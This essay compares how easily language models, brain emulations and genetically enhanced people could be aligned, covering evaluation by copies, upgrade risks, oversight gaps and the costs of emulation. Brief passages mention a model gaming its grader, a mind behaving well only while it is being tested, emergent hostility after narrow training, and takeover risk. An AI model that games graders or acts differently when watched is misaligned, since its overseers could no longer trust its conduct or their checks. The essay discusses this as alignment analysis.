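People who think alignment has gone better than expected can point to the scenario in which an AI asked to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Current models can interpret the request correctly, as one that rules out paralysis. Developers can also describe good conduct in ordinary language, reward examples of it and often get better conduct in new situations. Few people in 2014 expected general-purpose AI to start out with so much knowledge of human values.

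The usual reply is that Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence could understand what people meant, but feared it would still pursue a different goal that its builders had already given it. This is a fair reading of his book, but in his example the machine gets its goal before it understands people. Language models learn human concepts first, while they are still weak enough for people to correct, and developers can use those concepts when they train the models' behavior. The o3 results are a reason for caution, because a model that understands what people want can also use that understanding to satisfy a grader.

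Paul Christiano, who invented preference training in its modern form and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, thinks the hard part of alignment is still ahead. In Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

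Both views fit the evidence so far, because almost all the successes come from models whose work people can still check, at least with effort. The disagreement is mainly about whether the same methods will work when people can no longer tell a good answer from one that only looks good. A grader that cannot tell the difference rewards both equally, however well the model understands what people want.

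Christiano hopes that AI systems will solve alignment themselves while they are improving rapidly. People would then have to judge the systems' alignment research, which is much harder to check than a computer program or a proof in Lean. Rosu and Wang knew what they had planted in each target, so they could see that their auditor was inventing problems. Researchers judging a new theory of how to control a superintelligence would have no known answer to compare it with.

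## Which features make a route easier to align

Some of the features that make language models easy or hard to align come from being software, which emulations would share. Others come from being trained rather than copied from a brain or born. Comparing the routes one feature at a time helps separate these two sources.

### Eth's J-curve

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, ranked three kinds of human-level AI by how closely they resemble a human brain: AI that programmers design from scratch, neuromorphic AI and emulation. Eth thought that systems more like a brain are messier, which makes it harder to give them chosen values, but that a very close copy brings human values with it. Eth therefore expected safety to follow a J-shaped curve, falling and then rising steeply as the resemblance grows. Neuromorphic AI would be the least safe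 of the three, as Bostrom had argued, and emulation the safest.

Eth accepted that someone would probably build more powerful AI after emulation, but argued that a team of able, ethical emulations would have a better chance than biological people of building it safely.

Language models don't fit on this curve, because they learned about fairness and betrayal from human writing even though their design draws little from the brain. The source of a mind's values is a separate feature from how closely its parts resemble neurons.

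| Feature | Machine learning | Emulation | Biological enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of values | Human writing, then further training | One person's brain, if the copy is good enough | Inborn drives and upbringing |
| Inspection | Full access, partial understanding | Full access, partial understanding | Very limited |
| Tests on copies | Thousands | Thousands, if ethical | None |
| More ability with the same values | Uncertain | Uncertain | Likely for small gains |
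| Time to a new generation | Months | Minutes for a copy, longer for an improved mind | 20 to 25 years |
| Lead over its overseers | Potentially vast | Small at first | Small, unless the gains are extreme |
| Who could build it | A few companies at the frontier | Perhaps one or two very rich projects | Many clinics, once the method works |

Suppose a company wants a bookkeeper who will not steal, and could employ an enhanced person, an emulation or a language model.

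### Where the values come from

A person's honesty comes from inborn drives, upbringing and years among other people, and embryo selection leaves all of these in place. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to make people much more intelligent, similarly prefers biological methods because they modify a normal human brain, whereas emulation has to build a working mind from scratch.

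An emulation would be honest only if the project copied whatever makes the original person honest. Benson-Tilsen points out that structures beneath the cortex have a lot to do with what people value, and that they are harder to model than the cortex because they are more varied. A project could therefore reproduce a person's reasoning before their values.

Whether an emulation can tolerate a small mistake depends on the mistake, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo. Eth expected small mistakes to be tolerable because brains are resilient. Patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, but small chemical changes affect how people learn and feel. Some antidepressants alter emotional processing, and a small variation in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for changing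 its synapses might therefore talk sensibly while its personality drifted from the original.

Millions of people take antidepressants and remain honest, so the comparison with drugs is less alarming than it sounds. But regulators approved those drugs after trials, and nobody has tested the effects of the errors an emulation might contain.

Machine learning could make the problem worse. A project that lacks measurements can train the missing parts until the whole system works, as researchers did with the fly's visual system. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that finding parts that work is much easier than finding parts that work as the human ones do. The result might resemble a particular person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge, because it learns from experience in a way that people don't.

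AI's disadvantage has meanwhile shrunk. Eth asked how anyone could spell out values such as fairness or happiness, and developers have since mostly avoided having to do so by training on text and human judgements. Later training can still teach a model to produce whatever its grader rates highly instead of acting on those values. The premise that emulations would have better values than AI is therefore weaker than it was in 2014, but the same premise about modestly enhanced people has barely changed.

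### Inspecting minds and testing copies

An employer can't look inside a human bookkeeper's head for a plan to steal. If the bookkeeper were an emulation or a language model, an investigator could read every number in it, but might not understand what the numbers mean.

Eth thought emulations would be easier to screen than AI, because psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies. The memo's author disagrees, since developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have put far more effort into testing it. The comparison is a little unfair, because an emulation's simulated neurons would be just as visible. But researchers already have tools for interpreting language models, and would have to develop most of the equivalents for an emulated brain. They also don't yet know how to tell whether an emulation is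 accurate. A researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, says there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

Copies allow an investigator to run the same mind from the same starting point many times. Suppose that a bookkeeper would steal in one situation out of every 1,000. A single trial would almost certainly miss this. With n independent trials, the chance of seeing at least one theft is

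1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 63% for 1,000 trials and 95% for 3,000. Nobody could do this with a human employee, who would remember the earlier trials. It also fails with any mind that recognises a test and behaves well until the test is over, however many copies the investigator runs.

For emulations, the ethical problem may be more serious than the practical one. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, expects conscious emulations to be vulnerable in ways their creators must consider. The Foresight Institute's report *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) lists failed uploads, privacy breaches and mistreatment among the participants' concerns. One speaker, Robert Long, presented emulations as an easy case for AI welfare because they are so similar to people. It is much harder to say whether a language model can suffer.

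A volunteer could agree to the tests before the scan, but a copy that changed its mind could not leave unless the project let it. Salamon's proposal to restart one person repeatedly was among the strongest safety arguments for emulation. A project that treated its emulations as people would have to give up much of that advantage.

### Raising ability without changing values

The company may later want its bookkeeper to become better at finding errors without becoming more willing to hide them.

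The memo expresses doubt that anyone could do this reliably with an emulation. Small chemical changes already alter personality, and making someone much more intelligent is a far larger intervention. Its effects may be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI whose design people control. In response to a similar worry, Eth said that emulations would not want to become people they disapproved of. But an emulation might not notice its values shifting, and it might approve of the new ones once they had. Small risks also accumulate. If each upgrade had a 5% chance of seriously damaging the person's values, the chance of getting through 20 upgrades unharmed would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

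Competition could select for such damage. At the Carboncopies workshop in 2019, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, suggested that an emulation might gain an advantage by giving up part of its humanity. Eth raised a milder version of this problem. People might choose unusually ethical volunteers for the first scans, but in the economy Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, employers would copy whichever emulations earned the most.

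Language model developers face the same difficulty, since training one model on insecure code made it hostile in unrelated conversations. They can at least restore a saved version without wronging a person.

Selecting embryos for a few extra IQ points is less likely to change values, because it uses combinations of genes much like those already in the population. But keeping the same values may not be enough. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), a list of objections to his own proposal, Benson-Tilsen notes that IQ, unlike wisdom, is easy to measure and therefore to increase. Raising intelligence without wisdom could be dangerous, just as a three-year-old with an adult's strength would be dangerous without an adult's self-control.

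### The lead over overseers and the number of builders

An ordinary auditor can check the work of a bookkeeper whose IQ is 7 points higher. If the gap is large enough, the auditor cannot tell sound accounts from a clever fraud unless a computer can check the accounts.

Eth thought emulations would start out close to their overseers in ability. In 2017 there were already 7 billion minds of human ability, and none had taken over the world. He also cited Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people. The memo's estimate, which assumes 20,000 graphics processors for each emulation, is about five times human speed at most. Each processor would handle about 4.3 million neurons and take 11 microseconds to update them. If the brain model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, running at five times human speed allows 20 microseconds per step, which leaves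 9 for everything else. Running at ten times human speed allows only 10 microseconds per step, which is too short to update the neurons.

Better chips could change these figures, but for now a project with a four-year lead, as in Salamon's example, would gain 20 years of research time instead of 4,000. But emulations this slow would also be much less likely to overwhelm everyone else, as supporters of a slow takeoff had hoped.

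Emulations would also be scarce. The memo's estimate starts from a forecast that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s, a common graphics processor, by the end of 2026. All of those chips together could run about 2,000 emulations, and 1% of the chips could run 20.

The number of groups that can build a new mind matters because each might cut corners to stay ahead of the others. Few groups could afford to scan a human brain, which would make an agreement easier but would also give the winner a great deal of power. By contrast, many clinics could offer embryo selection, and Benson-Tilsen considers it neither practical nor ethical to reserve strong enhancement for a chosen few.

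AI falls somewhere between the two. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes "Red" research, large training runs based on proven ideas, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Governments can find a Red project by its demand for chips and electricity. Blue research needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation, and if its ideas make training cheaper, more people could build AI.

### Quick cycles and late mistakes

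Copying, editing and short cycles helped machine learning advance quickly, and they also make its systems easy to experiment on. But they leave less time to correct a mistake before the next generation inherits it:

generations that inherit a flaw ≈ time to find and fix it / time between generations

If a flaw takes a year to find and developers train a new model every three months, about four more generations of models will have the flaw by the time it is found. With embryo selection, people would have about 20 years to find a flaw before the first selected children had children of their own.

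Short experiments also reduce the time it takes to find a flaw. If automated tests find it in a month, even a three-month cycle leaves enough time to fix it, so it matters most whether a flaw appears in tests or only after people rely on the system. Sandberg said at the Carboncopies workshop that the worst case is an AI that works reasonably well until it suddenly becomes dangerous and people can no longer avoid the danger. He wanted problems to appear earlier, while the systems were still manageable.

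Flaws also appear late on a slow route. A harmful effect of embryo selection might emerge only when the first children were 30. By then, clinics could have selected millions more embryos, and nobody could withdraw the people born from them as a company withdraws a model.

The speed of experiments and the speed of deployment are partly separate choices. A developer could run thousands of tests on one model and wait a year before training a stronger one. Tests on people can't be sped up in the same way, because lifelong effects take a lifetime to observe. Machine learning can therefore keep its advantages for testing while deployment slows, but only if there are few enough developers, or strong enough governments, to stop a race.

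### Making people smarter during a halt

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, called for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence and suggested making people smarter in the meantime. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky sees enhancement as perhaps the main way to avoid disaster once people have delayed AGI, because much smarter people might solve alignment.

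Benson-Tilsen's own target is many people who are seven standard deviations above average. That corresponds to an IQ of 205, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. In the 2024 overview he dismisses cognitive drugs and puts the ceiling for editing genes in adult brains at two or three standard deviations. He also notes that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record, which makes implants with millions of connections unsafe. He therefore favours changing the genome before conception or soon after it, by editing stem cells or by repeated selection. He estimates the gain from repeated selection as follows:

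gain = selection on the score × correlation between score and IQ × 15

Ten standard deviations of selection with a correlation of one third would add 50 IQ points. But that correlation is for unrelated people and partly reflects family background. The within-family effects measured so far, 0.15 to 0.45, would give a gain of about 22 to 68 points. Even 68 points is well short of the 105 he wants, and it extrapolates far beyond the data.

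His main argument for enhancement, which resembles Bostrom's, is that people have to align AGI on the first try, so they depend on theory and foresight more than on trial and error. He adds what philosophers call a reversal test. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help.

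He admits that this is not a proof, and his 2026 article includes a good reply to the argument. Institutions have adapted to people as they are, so the present level of intelligence could be the safest for now even if nobody chose it. Laws and public opinion change through persuasion and negotiation, which extra intelligence may not speed up much, while research into new AI methods depends heavily on difficult ideas. Enhanced people could therefore advance AI faster than society could learn to regulate them or their work. They might also take jobs at AI companies for the salary instead of doing alignment research.

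A commenter on the article adds that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. This suggests that intelligence alone does not make people choose the most important problem, though most of these people have never been offered a job working on AI risk.

Timing is the more immediate problem. A critic in the discussion of *New cause area* points out that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Its author replies that a pause in AI development is the top priority in any case, and that a way out in 40 years is better than one in 50. *FAQ*, a defence of the genetic approach, concedes that the approach is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, but argues against being so confident that it will.

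The reply is correct, but it means the halt would have to last for decades. If a halt had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 45% chance of lasting 40 years and a 36% chance of lasting 50. Speeding up enhancement by a decade would help a good deal, but the halt would still be more likely than not to collapse first.

### Connectomics for alignment

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, has proposed using brain maps before a complete emulation exists. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he divides the brain into parts that learn, such as the cortex, and parts that supply the drives, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He wants scientists to understand the drives first, especially those behind compassion and other social instincts. Otherwise, people could build a powerful brain-like learning system before they know how to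 make it care about anyone.

Byrnes thinks a connectome would help much more with the drives than with learning. A map of the cortex mainly records what one animal has already learned, much as a language model's parameters do, and reveals little about how it learns. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and a map would show researchers which ones to study. A defender of the idea, in the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, estimates that scientists characterise about ten of these groups of neurons a year, out of a few thousand, so the work would take centuries at that rate.

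The proposal is most useful if future AI learns as brains do. In 2023 Byrnes expected language models to level off before they could radically transform the world, but they have since advanced much further than that forecast implied. He also thought it was "not crazy to hope" for a complete primate connectome in the 2020s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led work on the fly connectome replied that even a mouse connectome within about a decade was somewhat optimistic.

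The critic in the same discussion is more worried about the wider emulation programme, because AI companies could use partial emulations long before anyone had a trustworthy emulation of a whole brain. He mentions Flourish, a company with a reported $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Both sides agree that a general push for emulation could do harm, but they disagree about whether research that might help align AI is worth a small risk of speeding it up. Each side's answer depends partly on how likely it thinks it is that people could delay AI for long.

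### Emulation after advanced AI

Thirty researchers at the Foresight Institute workshop in May 2023 considered whether they could speed up emulation enough to make AI safer. The organisers set three conditions: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to accelerate emulation significantly, and the effort must not create other serious risks or ethical problems.

Some speakers were very optimistic. Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome thought that scanning every synapse in a human brain could take a year and cost less than $100 million. The microscope components alone for a one-year scan would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, according to the 2026 memo. Another group proposed a "lo-fi" mouse upload for about $10 million. They would film a mouse throughout its life, train a neural network to behave like it, and compare the result with a scan of its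 brain. The participants voted for the most promising projects, and the winners received grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

The first condition looks much harder to meet now that several forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers within a few years. Meeting the second would take far more money than the field has. The argument over partial emulations concerns the third.

The memo's author therefore asks how soon emulation could follow if AGI arrived tomorrow. Even advanced AI would have to wait for cells to grow and tissue to react:

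- Learning how neurons and synapses change would take 3 to 12 months.
- Testing the method on at least one mouse would take 2 to 4 months.
- Scanning a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

These steps mostly have to happen in order, so they add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo's author thinks they could take about six months if almost everything goes right, but that more than a year is more realistic. The first emulation would then cost 40 to 200 times as much per hour of work as the person it was copied from. AI systems that could do most of the same work would already exist and cost less. Tallinn made a similar point in 2019, when he said that using emulation to keep up with AI was like helping horses compete with cars.

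Emulation might still be worth pursuing because even one emulation would give researchers a working example of human values to study. But according to the memo, researchers can already interview living people and run experiments with them, and language models contain a rich picture of human moral reasoning. The memo's view is that the case for emulation is strong only if governments halt AI development between AGI and superintelligence until emulations are ready.

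Spending money on emulation now would then help only if it made emulations ready just before such a halt collapsed. If the halt has a chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and the spending saves Δ months, the chance of this is roughly

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

The memo assumes that emulation takes 12 months and that $100 million of early spending saves 0.3 of a month. The chance that this saving makes emulations arrive in time is only 0.9% even at the most favourable value of h, one in twelve, and the memo uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure. Multiplying that 0.3% by a 1% chance that such a halt happens and emulations are useful, and by an assumed 10-point reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time, gives a total reduction of three in a million.

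The author calls the calculation very stylised and worked out many of the estimates with Claude. The result depends most on the assumed 1% chance of a useful halt. Raising that chance to 30% would make the benefit 30 times as large, though still below one in 10,000.

An emulation that depended on AI in this way would also be a poor check on AI, because people could trust the emulated person only if they already trusted the AI's account of how that person's synapses change.
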